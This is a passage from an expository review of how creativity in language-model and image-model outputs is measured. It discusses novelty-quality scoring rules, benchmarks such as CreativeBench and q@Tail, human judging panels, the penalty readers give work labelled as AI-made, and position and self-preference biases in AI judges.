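When they then raised the sampling temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2, the share of unseen n-grams kept rising. The combined score rose at first, then fell once the text had become so poor that more originality couldn't make up for it. The highest temperature would have scored best on a metric that counts only unseen n-grams. The best temperature also differed between tasks, so the study doesn't identify one good setting.

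Larger models in this small group usually scored higher, mainly because their answers were higher in quality. Going from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B raised average quality from 0.61 to 0.77 on stories and from 0.28 to 0.46 on MacGyver problems, with little change in originality. On verse, originality rose and quality fell slightly. The larger Pythia model did worse than the smaller one on stories.

Post-training had a bigger effect. The combined score on verse, measured with 5-grams, was 0.26 for the base OLMo-7B, 0.59 for its post-trained version and 0.36 for the dataset's own reference lines. On MacGyver problems, post-training raised the score from 0.43 to 0.56, still well below the references' 0.73. Originality rose along with quality, which seems to contradict an earlier study in which the Creativity Index fell after models had learned from human preferences. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest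 the results differ because the earlier study compared outputs with a large collection of web text, while theirs used the model's own training data. They tested only one pair of base and post-trained models, though, and because they took one answer per prompt, they couldn't have noticed a model that gives the same original line every time.

Prompting helped much less. Asking the post-trained model for rare, high-quality answers raised originality on verse and stories but somewhat lowered quality, and it worsened the combined score on MacGyver problems. A larger or post-trained model could reach combinations of originality and quality that the smaller or base model couldn't. Changing the temperature or prompt mostly moved the same model along its existing Pareto front, trading one for the other.

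I would be more careful with the comparison to people.

The first version's abstract reports that the models' text is less novel than human writing, but one of the three sets of references came from a story dataset written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The quality ratings are a weak point of the method. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 for stories, 0.61 for verse and 0.62 for MacGyver problems. At a correlation of 0.6, the AI judge's ratings account for only about 36% of the variation in the human ones. On a five-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grades are 0.25 apart. If a judge rates output C one grade too high, its quality rises to 0.45, its product to 0.43 and its harmonic mean to 0.61, and it beats B under both rules. Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over 250 prompts, but a consistent bias toward familiar writing would not.

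Averages can also hide rare excellent outputs, so Padmakumar and colleagues report the best tenth of each model's answers separately. Measured with 6-grams, OLMo-1B's stories scored 0.19 below the references on average, but its best tenth scored only 0.01 below theirs. On verse, the post-trained OLMo-7B scored 0.23 above the references on average, but its best tenth scored 0.03 below theirs. The 0.03 gap is small, is based on 25 lines, and disappears with 4-grams or 5-grams. Still, the best tenth is the more useful measure for someone who plans to generate fifty lines and keep one, while the average is more useful for someone who will publish every output.

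### The product in computer code

Code avoids part of the judging problem because a computer can run a program and check its output. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores each program by multiplying its novelty by its quality, which is whether it passes its tests. When quality can only be 0 or 1, a program keeps its novelty score if it passes and otherwise scores 0.

The benchmark's two parts are based on Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity. The combinational part has 1,308 problems whose solutions must combine code from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms, in one program. Novelty in this part is the solution's average distance from the source programs. The exploratory part has 551 problems that forbid the usual method. In one, the program must find the most hamburgers a cook can make from given stock, prices and a budget without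 using binary search, the standard way to find such a maximum. Novelty in this part is the solution's distance from the solution to the same problem without the restriction.

The distance between programs is the sum of two measures, one based on their embeddings and the other on their sets of four-character sequences. Renaming a variable changed the embedding distance by 0.0008, while different models' solutions to the same problem were 0.08 apart on average, so cosmetic edits add little to the embedding distance.

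Among the Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones passed more tests, but their novelty stayed level or fell. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling". However, their novelty averages include programs that fail, so some of the small models' apparent novelty may come from errors that put a program far from the standard solution.

The results table suggests how much this can matter. On the combinational problems, Qwen2.5-7B had an average novelty of 1.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 1.64. Dividing each model's creativity score by its pass rate gives the average novelty of its working programs alone, and this reverses the order, with about 1.8 for Qwen and 1.4 for Gemini. But Qwen solved only 9% of the problems and Gemini 36%, so the two averages cover different sets of problems and don't show that Qwen is more inventive.

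In the same table, average novelty on the combinational problems ranged only from 1.53 to 1.66 across every model and method, while pass rates ranged from 9% to 39%. When two scores are multiplied, the one that varies most has the most influence on the ranking. Multiplying novelty by pass rate here therefore gives a ranking that depends almost entirely on correctness, however important the designer considered novelty.

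Doubling every novelty score leaves a product ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. If the novelty scale in the worked example ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, outputs A, B and C would have novelty scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.975. Their products would be 0.54, 0.48 and 0.20, so A would rank first. With the harmonic mean, even doubling the novelty scores can change the ranking. In this example, it would move A from just behind C to well ahead of it.

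Wang, Nguyen and colleagues checked their scale by normalising the scores, which moved no model by more than one place in the creativity ranking. That is reassuring about the ranking, but it would also be expected if correctness mostly determines a model's place. The automatic rankings agreed well with those of human experts on a sample (a rank correlation of 0.78). The experts were three master's students in computer science, and part of the agreement may arise because both sets of rankings place working programs above broken ones.

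### A gate that every model passes

Nakajima and colleagues use a gate in their conditional DAT, where the words must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Novelty is the ordinary DAT score. Appropriateness is the average similarity between the cue and the words, on a scale where a word with no similarity to the cue scores 100 out of 200. Multiplying by this score would work badly, for the reason just given, but the scale is adequate for a gate, which needs only a cut-off.

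A model passes the cut-off if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is higher than that of randomly drawn nouns and the difference is statistically significant at the 0.001 level. All fifteen models passed at every temperature tested, so the final ranking is by novelty alone.

This gate is very easy to pass. At the middle temperature, about nine answers would have been enough to tell even the least distinct model from random words. The gate also applies to a model's average, so a model can pass while some of its lists have little to do with the cue. And a significance test gets easier to pass as the number of answers grows, which is odd for a minimum standard. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that the right minimum is an open question.

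With the current gate, smaller and faster models generally ranked highest, while larger, more advanced ones chose words closer to the cue and to each other. A stricter gate could reverse that order. The Pareto front removes this disagreement because it includes both kinds of model, and no model is best at both novelty and quality.

Part of the trade-off is geometric, because words that are all close to one cue can't be very far from each other. If seven words have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the cue, their novelty score can't exceed 87.5, and at 0.7 the ceiling drops to about 60. Geometry doesn't explain why advanced models stay close to the cue at the expense of novelty. Nakajima and colleagues suspect scaling, instruction tuning and safety training, but they present this as a hypothesis, and the finished models they compared differ in many ways. The ranking also depends on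 the embeddings used for scoring. Three embedding models gave similar rankings, but the ranking from a fourth, BERT, didn't correlate significantly with any of them.

### Quality on the most unusual prompts

In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) start from the product of novelty and quality and end with a measure of quality alone. They argue that creativity benchmarks mostly test how well models perform where prompts, answers or both are rare. They credit the product formula to Padmakumar and colleagues, who use the harmonic mean instead. The difference matters because the derivation needs a score that rises in proportion to quality, and the harmonic mean does not.

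Give each prompt a novelty score S between 0 and 1, and let q be a model's average quality on that prompt. The model's creativity on the benchmark is

C = average over prompts of S × q

One can rewrite this as a sum over novelty thresholds t:

C = ∫₀¹ H(t) × A(t) dt

H(t) is the share of prompts whose novelty is at least t, and A(t) is the model's average quality on those prompts. Suppose a benchmark has three prompts with the same novelty and quality scores as outputs A, B and C. For thresholds up to 0.2, all three prompts count and their average quality is 0.567, so this range contributes 0.2 × 1 × 0.567 = 0.113. From 0.2 to 0.6, two prompts remain with an average quality of 0.4, which adds 0.4 × ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.107. From 0.6 to 0.95, only the last prompt remains, which adds 0.35 × ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.023. The total is 0.243, the same as the average of novelty × quality across the three prompts.

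The most unusual prompt counts at every threshold up to 0.95, and the most familiar one only up to 0.2, so the same improvement in quality counts 4.75 times as much on the unusual prompt. This difference is the argument for using q@Tail, a shortcut that averages a model's quality on only the most novel prompts in a benchmark, for example the top quarter. It ranks models in the same order as C only if the differences in quality on the other prompts don't outweigh those on the most novel prompts.

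S combines the share of a prompt's 4-grams that are missing from the Pile, a large text collection, with the same share for the answers, averaged over all the models tested. Every model therefore gets the same S for a given prompt, and none gets credit for the novelty of its own answer. A competent stock reply to a strange request can score very well. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that C need not equal the average product for a model's own answers.

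One test of the idea compared model rankings on a creative-writing benchmark with the creative-writing ranking from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The benchmark's prompts were sorted into five groups by novelty, and the models were ranked separately on each. Agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), was 0.06 to 0.15 in the three more familiar groups and 0.39 and 0.33 in the two most novel. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed much the same pattern.

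The science result may mean that unusual prompts bring out creativity even on an exam, or that they are better at separating generally strong models from weak ones. The second reading is hard to dismiss, because LM Arena's creative-writing ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with its overall ranking. The pattern was also missing or slightly reversed on three of six further benchmarks. Across eight writing benchmarks, the link between novelty and agreement was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.53).

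Wang, Huang and colleagues also used q@Tail to compare ten methods meant to make models more creative, on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only min-p sampling beat the unmodified models. Min-p discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. It raised quality on the most novel quarter of prompts by 18% but lowered the overall novelty of the answers by 16%.

The study's published averages for overall quality and novelty allow a comparison with the other rules. Multiplying averages isn't quite the same as averaging products, so the first two results below are approximate.

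| Rule | Best of the eleven settings |
|---|---|
| Product | Convergent-divergent thinking, a prompting method (0.25) |
| Harmonic mean | Convergent-divergent thinking (0.50) |
| Quality gate at 0.5, then novelty | Unmodified models (0.45) |
| Quality gate at 0.4, then novelty | Self-consistency, which compares several sampled answers (0.53) |
| Quality gate at 0.2, then novelty | Doubled temperature (0.61) |
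| q@Tail | Min-p sampling (0.56) |

Under the product, min-p scores lower than the unmodified models (0.21 against 0.23). All five settings in the table are on the Pareto front. The other six are not, because for each of them another setting has both higher quality and higher novelty. A developer can discard those six without deciding how much oddity to tolerate, but has to decide that before choosing among the remaining five.

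## How well do human judges recognise creative work?

Most formulas for combining novelty and quality depend on human opinion at some point, because researchers check automatic quality scores against people's ratings. Those ratings vary with who the judges are, what they know about the author and how strange the work is. Psychologists have had a standard procedure for collecting these ratings since 1982, when Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique.

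### Agreement among independent experts

Amabile's technique leaves the definition of creativity to the judges. A work counts as creative to the extent that suitable observers, judging separately, agree that it is. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone makes the same kind of thing, such as a paper collage, from the same materials or prompt. The task has to leave room for very different results.
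2. The researcher recruits judges who know the field, for instance artists to judge collages.
3. The judges get no criteria and no training, so each uses their own sense of what is creative.
4. Each judge works alone, sees the works in a different random order and rates them relative to one another, not against the great works of the field.
5. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and appeal. The researcher can then check whether "creative" means more to them than "well made" or "likeable".
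6. The researcher measures how far the judges agree, and uses their average ratings only if they agree well enough.

An average can be reliable even when the individual judges aren't. If any two judges' ratings correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between judges (r) is 0.3, the combined ratings of three judges have a reliability of 0.56, and those of ten judges have a reliability of 0.81. At 0.81, a second panel of ten similar judges would rank the works in much the same order, although one judge's opinion would still be a poor guide to another's.

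Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, either. The experts on the Paris Salon jury that rejected Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass* in 1863 may have agreed because they shared a taste. Another limit is that the ratings in step 4 are relative, so a panel that sees only AI stories will give high marks to the best of them. Comparing AI with people therefore requires the panel to rate human and AI work together.

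The alternative is to tell judges exactly what to look for. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) does this for fiction with fourteen yes-or-no tests adapted from the Torrance tests, a family of creativity tests from the 1960s. They include whether a story avoids clichés and whether its ending feels earned. Ten experts applied them to twelve *New Yorker* stories and 36 stories by language models from 2023. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 85% of the tests, while the models' stories passed about 9% to 30%, depending on the model.

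A checklist shows where a story failed, which an overall rating doesn't. But it assumes a view of what good fiction is, so a story with deliberately flat characters loses marks for them. The human stories had also been published in one of the most selective magazines in the world, while the models, which are now several generations old, wrote theirs from one-sentence plot summaries.

### Professional writers against language models

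Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, with three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Both groups wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. In one condition, the models worked from the writers' instructions and a few examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

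The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without seeing who had written which. The writers never judged their own excerpts. For each pair, the judges chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

| How often judges chose the AI excerpt | Professional writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
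| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 58% | 70% |

The lower two rows are the study's own predicted shares, and the upper two are converted from its odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one does. With only two options, that is the square of the ordinary odds. The writers' ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning therefore means odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a 74% share for the AI excerpt. Reading 8.16 as ordinary odds would wrongly give 89%. By the same arithmetic, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over prompted models is closer to two and a half or three to one.

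*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Expert judges preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time when the models were prompted, but preferred the AI excerpt 62% of the time after the models were fine-tuned. This probably isn't an independent replication, because the paper describes the same task, again with 28 writers as both competitors and judges.

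The reversal is strong evidence that professional writers can prefer AI prose when they don't know where it came from. It is weaker evidence about creativity, because neither question was about whether the writing was new. Good imitation does well on the style question, and the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything the author had published. The human writers had to give up their own voices, which are presumably a large part of what makes them good. A fairer test of creativity would let both the writers and the model write without imitating anyone.

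It is also unclear how well the judges could tell which excerpts were AI-written. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more likely Pangram rated one to be AI-written, the less often the professional writers chose it. They may have disliked the clichés, or they may have recognised AI text and marked it down for that. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the link between detectability and the writers' choices, so both explanations remain possible. General readers' choices were much less closely linked to detectability.

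### Why experts and general readers disagree

The two groups differed most on prompted text, where the professionals clearly preferred the human writing and the general readers mildly preferred the AI's. The professionals also agreed more with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, against 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. The general readers leaned towards AI as a group, but they agreed on individual pairs little more often than that lean alone would produce.

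Expert and lay judges also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked each judge to explain their judgments in a few sentences. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, or said that a passage had moved them without saying how. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, and how imagery and syntax contributed to the passage as a whole.

General readers are the right judges of whether general readers will enjoy a text. They are less suited to judging novelty, because readers recognise a phrase as stale only if they have seen it before, and professional writers have usually read far more fiction. But when one of the professional writers who did the close reading for Saakyan and colleagues found a phrase creative, the others often didn't.

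Experts' standards can also change once they learn which text was written by AI. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of their writers that they had preferred AI text, then interviewed them. Many said they could no longer tell good AI writing from human writing, and some now valued writing more for its process and intention than for its aesthetic quality. That position is respectable, and some philosophers hold it for independent reasons. But a judge who adopts it only after seeing the result is applying a different standard, so the blind choice is still the better record of what the writer thought of the text.

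Tutone and colleagues compared AI stories with amateur work, collecting blind ratings of 100 stories that people had written in response to online prompts and 100 by five language models. Average creativity was 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones, a difference well within chance. Similar models can therefore be rated as creative as humans or less creative, depending on whether they are compared with *New Yorker* writers or with people who write for fun.

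### Drawings from an abstract shape

In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026) showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists. Each person listed the pictures they imagined a shape might become and drew one of them.

The AI drawings came from Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that the researchers tuned on the human drawings so that its output would look similar. They also gave it the abstract shapes, along with a prompt that included a participant's idea in the "human-inspired" condition but not in the "self-guided" condition. This gave 1,000 images in all. Then 255 online raters, who weren't told where the images came from, each scored 120 of them for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

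The artists' drawings scored highest on the combined creativity scale. The non-artists' drawings scored 0.35 lower, the human-inspired AI's 0.43 lower and the self-guided AI's 0.83 lower. Adding one person's idea to the prompt therefore closed about five-sixths of the gap between the self-guided AI and the non-artists. Rondini and colleagues say this put the AI on a par with non-artists. This slightly overstates the result, because the remaining difference only narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) and the non-artists scored significantly higher on originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

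They also conclude that current models can't be creative on their own, which goes further than the experiment supports. People had a stage for listing ideas and picking one, but the self-guided condition left it out. A language model could have supplied the ideas instead of a person, but the study didn't test that arrangement. It also didn't test newer models that handle both text and images, because their makers don't allow the tuning it needed. The study does show that much of the credit for a guided image may belong to whoever had the idea.

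The ratings illustrate steps 5 and 6 of Amabile's technique. Reliability was between 0.77 and 0.86, but this was with about 30 ratings per image. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to the 0.80 for originality gives a correlation of only about 0.12 between two individual raters. Some of that disagreement may come from raters who are generous or strict throughout, as people who reported responding strongly to art gave higher scores to every category. The average ranking of the four groups can still be trusted, even though a single rater's score for a single drawing means very little.

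A single underlying factor also explained about 82% of the variation in the five human scores, so the scores mostly reflected one overall opinion of each picture. Since liking was one of the scales, the study can't show that the raters judged creativity separately from how much they liked the picture.

### What an AI label changes

All of these studies hid the author because people rate the same work differently when they think a machine made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on this, with 27,491 participants across sixteen preregistered experiments. The researchers had people read creative writing, mostly by ChatGPT, and varied only what they told participants about the author. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less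 Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

The researchers changed the story's point of view, described the AI in more human terms and presented the text as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty. In one experiment with prize-winning human stories, the penalty was about as large when readers thought a person had used AI as when they thought AI had written the whole story.

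Readers who believed AI was involved found the writing less authentic, and this statistically explained much of the drop. But readers don't seem to detect a lack of authenticity in the text itself. In Tutone and colleagues' blind ratings, the AI stories scored slightly higher on authenticity than the human ones (3.50 against 3.27), though the difference could be due to chance because the study compared eleven qualities.

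People show a similar bias against AI pictures. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled earlier experiments and found small negative effects on what viewers perceived and how they felt about the art, and a moderate negative effect on judgments involving knowledge and meaning. Results varied considerably between studies, partly with the viewers' age and the style of art, so the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people see AI art. The experiments date from January 2017 to September 2024 (PsyPost, *Bias against AI art is so deep*), and attitudes may have changed since.

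A more recent experiment seems to contradict all this. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 Americans each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The author line named either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, or was missing. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

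The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The AI label lowered the average score by 0.20 points, or about 4%, while the earlier average penalty of 6.2% would be about 0.3 points. A rough 95% confidence interval from the published averages and spreads runs from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a benefit of about 0.2. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier average and also with no penalty, as Todasco and Cesare acknowledge. Dropping the 43 participants who couldn't recall the author line may also have made the groups less comparable, because participants forgot it most often for one of the stories with the human label.

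Rating scales may miss some preferences. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) describes one experiment with a rating scale and another in which people chose between two works. The choices showed a preference for human art that the ratings didn't reliably detect.

Todasco and Cesare did find that the label greatly changed how much effort readers thought the story had taken. They guessed about 148 minutes when it was labelled as human-written and about six when it was labelled as AI-written. Readers who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who all saw the AI label. This is only a correlation, and enjoying a story may lead readers to assume it took longer to write. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, so an average effect near zero does not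 rule out a penalty among some readers.

Whether the label effect is an error depends on the definition of creativity. If creativity depends only on the finished product, two identical texts are equally creative and any difference between their ratings is a mistake. If it also requires intention or independence from sources, the author's identity is evidence of how creative the text is. The author's identity can also affect judgments of novelty, since a reader who knows that a chatbot wrote a metaphor may reasonably suspect that it has given thousands of other people the same one. Researchers who accept this can still hide the author from raters and then consider facts about the process explicitly, instead of letting each rater guess at them.

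### Do people mark down the very novel?

Blinding doesn't remove a bias against unfamiliar work. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012) argued in *The Bias Against Creativity* that people say they want creative ideas but reject them when they feel uncertain. In one experiment, they created uncertainty by telling some participants that they might win extra money in a lottery. These participants still said they valued creativity, but on a timed word-sorting test they linked unpleasant words with creativity more readily than with practicality.

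In another experiment, participants first wrote an essay arguing either that problems have several correct solutions or that they have only one. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric and cool the foot. Those who had argued for a single solution rated the idea as less creative than the other group did. The experiments were small, the sorting test is a contested measure of attitudes, and ratings of one shoe can't show how people judge new ideas in general.

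Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern among experts with real money at stake. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, they randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 researchers, who produced 2,130 evaluations without knowing who had written the proposals. A proposal counted as more novel if it combined keywords that had rarely or never appeared together in the medical literature. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The second result suggests that expertise also makes judges more critical.

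Neither study used AI outputs, and there is less evidence about how people judge those. Tutone and colleagues' human raters gave slightly lower marks on nearly every quality to stories with higher perplexity. But the strongest correlation was only −0.23, and a story can have high perplexity because it is clumsy rather than original. There is also evidence that the raters whose preferences developers use to train chatbots prefer familiar text.

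But marking down the unfamiliar can be reasonable. A judge's impression of any work is partly mistaken, and it is likely to be more mistaken when the work resembles nothing the judge knows. A sensible judge therefore relies less on the impression and more on what is usual for work of that kind:

estimate = average + reliability × (impression − average)

Suppose the average proposal deserves 5 out of 10 and two proposals look like an 8 to a judge. If the judge's impression has a reliability of 0.8 for the familiar proposal and 0.4 for the novel one, the best estimates of what they deserve are 7.4 and 6.2. The novel proposal gets a lower score even though the judge isn't biased against novelty.

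If this reply is right, the same caution should raise the score of novel work that looks bad, which researchers could test. If both proposals looked like a 3, the estimates would be 3.4 for the familiar one and 4.2 for the novel one. Caution therefore can't explain why a judge would mark novel work down whether it looks good or bad. The judge might believe that novel proposals are worse on average, which could be true but needs evidence. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't settle the question, since nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

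Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, found that highly novel papers had more variable citation records than other papers. They were more likely to end up among the most cited, though recognition came late. Whether a novel idea is worth the risk depends on how many ideas one can try. Suppose a safe idea is always worth 5, while a novel one has a 10% chance of being worth 40 and is otherwise worth nothing. Someone who can try only one idea should choose the safe one, since the novel one is worth 4 on average. Someone who can try ten novel ideas and keep the best has a 65% chance of getting one worth 40. AI systems make it easy to produce many attempts, which weakens the case for caution wherever a failure does no harm.

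A reasonable fear of risk doesn't justify every low creativity score. Doubts about whether the nanotechnology shoe would work are relevant to its value, and so to its creativity. But the judge should record them as doubts about value, because a single low creativity score doesn't show whether the judge found the idea stale, useless or merely uncertain.

### Putting a panel together

To avoid these problems, researchers can start by hiding each work's author from the judges. They can easily check whether the author stayed hidden by asking the judges at the end to guess which works were by AI. If the judges guess well, the researchers can test whether the guesses predict the ratings better than the quality of the work does.

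Judges need to be familiar with the kind of work they are judging. A study of popular appeal should also include ordinary readers and analyse their ratings separately. Judges should rate novelty and value separately and be able to say how sure they are of each rating. A panel needs more judges when they agree less. If their ratings correlate at 0.4, six judges are enough for a reliability of 0.8, but at 0.12 it takes about thirty.

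Human and AI work should be matched on revision and selection as well as prompt and length. If the people could revise their stories, the models should be able to revise theirs, and if an editor picked the best of a hundred human stories, someone should pick the best of a hundred AI stories. Otherwise the comparison partly measures editing. Researchers should also report whether the humans were professionals, students or hobbyists, since this can decide which side wins.

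The results should also show how much the judges disagree. If half the panel gives a story 7 out of 7 and the other half gives it 1, its average is 4, the same as a story that every judge rates 4, even though the divisive story is more likely to contain something new.

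## Do AI judges favour predictable writing?

Researchers often use an AI judge for creative work because a panel of thirty readers is slow and expensive, but they have no answer key to check the judge against. A model trained to predict text may give higher scores to text that is easy to predict.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge either scores one text at a time or chooses between two. When it scores one text, its prompt contains the text, a rubric and a scale. In *LLM Review* (2026), for example, GPT-4o rates science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on aspects such as character depth and speculative logic. A 0 means possible plagiarism and poor quality, and a 5 means highly creative, good writing. A well-written story with a copied plot has no obvious place on this scale, because each score combines novelty and value.

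A judge's score for one quality can influence its scores for the others. When Tutone and colleagues first asked for eleven scores in a single prompt, the scores were too closely correlated to distinguish a fluent but derivative story from a rough but original one. They then asked for each score in a new conversation.

In a pairwise set-up, the judge sees two texts, A and B, and picks one. Researchers can read its preference from the probabilities it gives to the two letters:

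score for A = P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

Many judges favour whichever text comes first, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders and average the results. If a story scores 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, its average is 0.7.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can strongly affect which one it picks. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models compared each other's answers to 194 prompts, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random error can't easily explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma 2 reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, about as often as a judge that ignored the answers and chose the first one 88% of the time. Averaging the results from both orders turns all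 these reversals into ties, which removes the position bias but also discards any real preference the judge had.

Some judges still agree with people fairly well. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the story people preferred in 73% of pairs, and models trained on human preferences reached 78%. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about 72% of the time on which of two research proposals was more original. GPT-5's counts of novel expressions also did reasonably well in Saakyan and colleagues' study.

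Older and smaller judges do worse. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that scores from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 on the Torrance-style tests for fiction had close to zero correlation with experts' scores. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of story structure had an average correlation of 0.44 with human annotators' ratings, about the same as the correlation between one annotator's ratings and the others'. Two smaller open judges had correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

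None of these figures shows whether the judges' errors favour familiar writing. A judge that agrees with people on 73% of pairs could choose the more familiar story in nearly all of the other 27%.

### Two hundred stories, judged blind

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, judged Tutone and colleagues' 200 stories. Like the human readers, it wasn't told who had written each one.

| Quality (out of 5) | Readers: human / AI stories | AI judge: human / AI stories |
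|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 / 3.18 | 4.68 / 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 / 3.18 | 4.20 / 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 / 3.08 | 4.65 / 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, while the readers did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, including originality and value. Those scores therefore didn't distinguish between the AI stories, even though five different models had written them.

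This ceiling makes the creativity scores hard to interpret. The judge's gap in favour of AI was 0.10, almost the same as the readers' 0.11, but it might have been much larger if the scale had more room at the top. The judge's gap is statistically significant mainly because its scores hardly vary. The novelty scores are better evidence of bias, because the judge gave the human stories only 4.20, which left room for a higher AI score. The judge's novelty gap was 0.70, compared with 0.15 for the readers.

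The judge also ranked the human stories differently from how the readers ranked them. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so the readers' averages are noisy and even an excellent judge would have had a fairly low tau. But the creativity ratings were about as noisy as the surprise ratings, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why tau was so much lower for surprise. The Creativity Index would not have been a good replacement for the judge, because its correlation with the readers' creativity ratings was only 0.07.

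Readers' creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, surprise and value. The AI judge's ratings were most closely related to elaboration and were not correlated with its own surprise scores. The judge seems to have based its creativity ratings mostly on how detailed the stories were.

Tutone and colleagues also measured how predictable each story was to the judge. Less predictable stories (those with higher perplexity) got lower scores on all eleven qualities. The correlation was moderate for novelty and originality, which one would expect to rise with perplexity. Among the AI stories alone, however, higher perplexity, measured with a smaller Llama model, was very weakly associated with higher scores. The overall pattern may therefore reflect the difference between human and AI stories more than predictability itself.

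Polish alone could explain that difference. The human stories were a random sample of posts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, while the AI stories came from strong recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge might score unedited amateur prose lower even if it doesn't penalise unusual writing.

The readers may also have missed some of the difference in polish. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose the Italian version read them in an AI's wording. If the judge read the English originals, it and those readers were rating slightly different texts.

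Tutone and colleagues call the judge's behaviour self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so "preference for AI text" would be more accurate. They tested only one judge and acknowledge that others may be biased to different degrees. Their conclusion that AI judges are "fundamentally unreliable" for creativity is therefore too broad, though it may well be right about this judge.

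### Self-preference and familiarity

Self-preference in the strict sense means that a judge favours its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it on pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested, and three of the others slightly undervalued their own answers.

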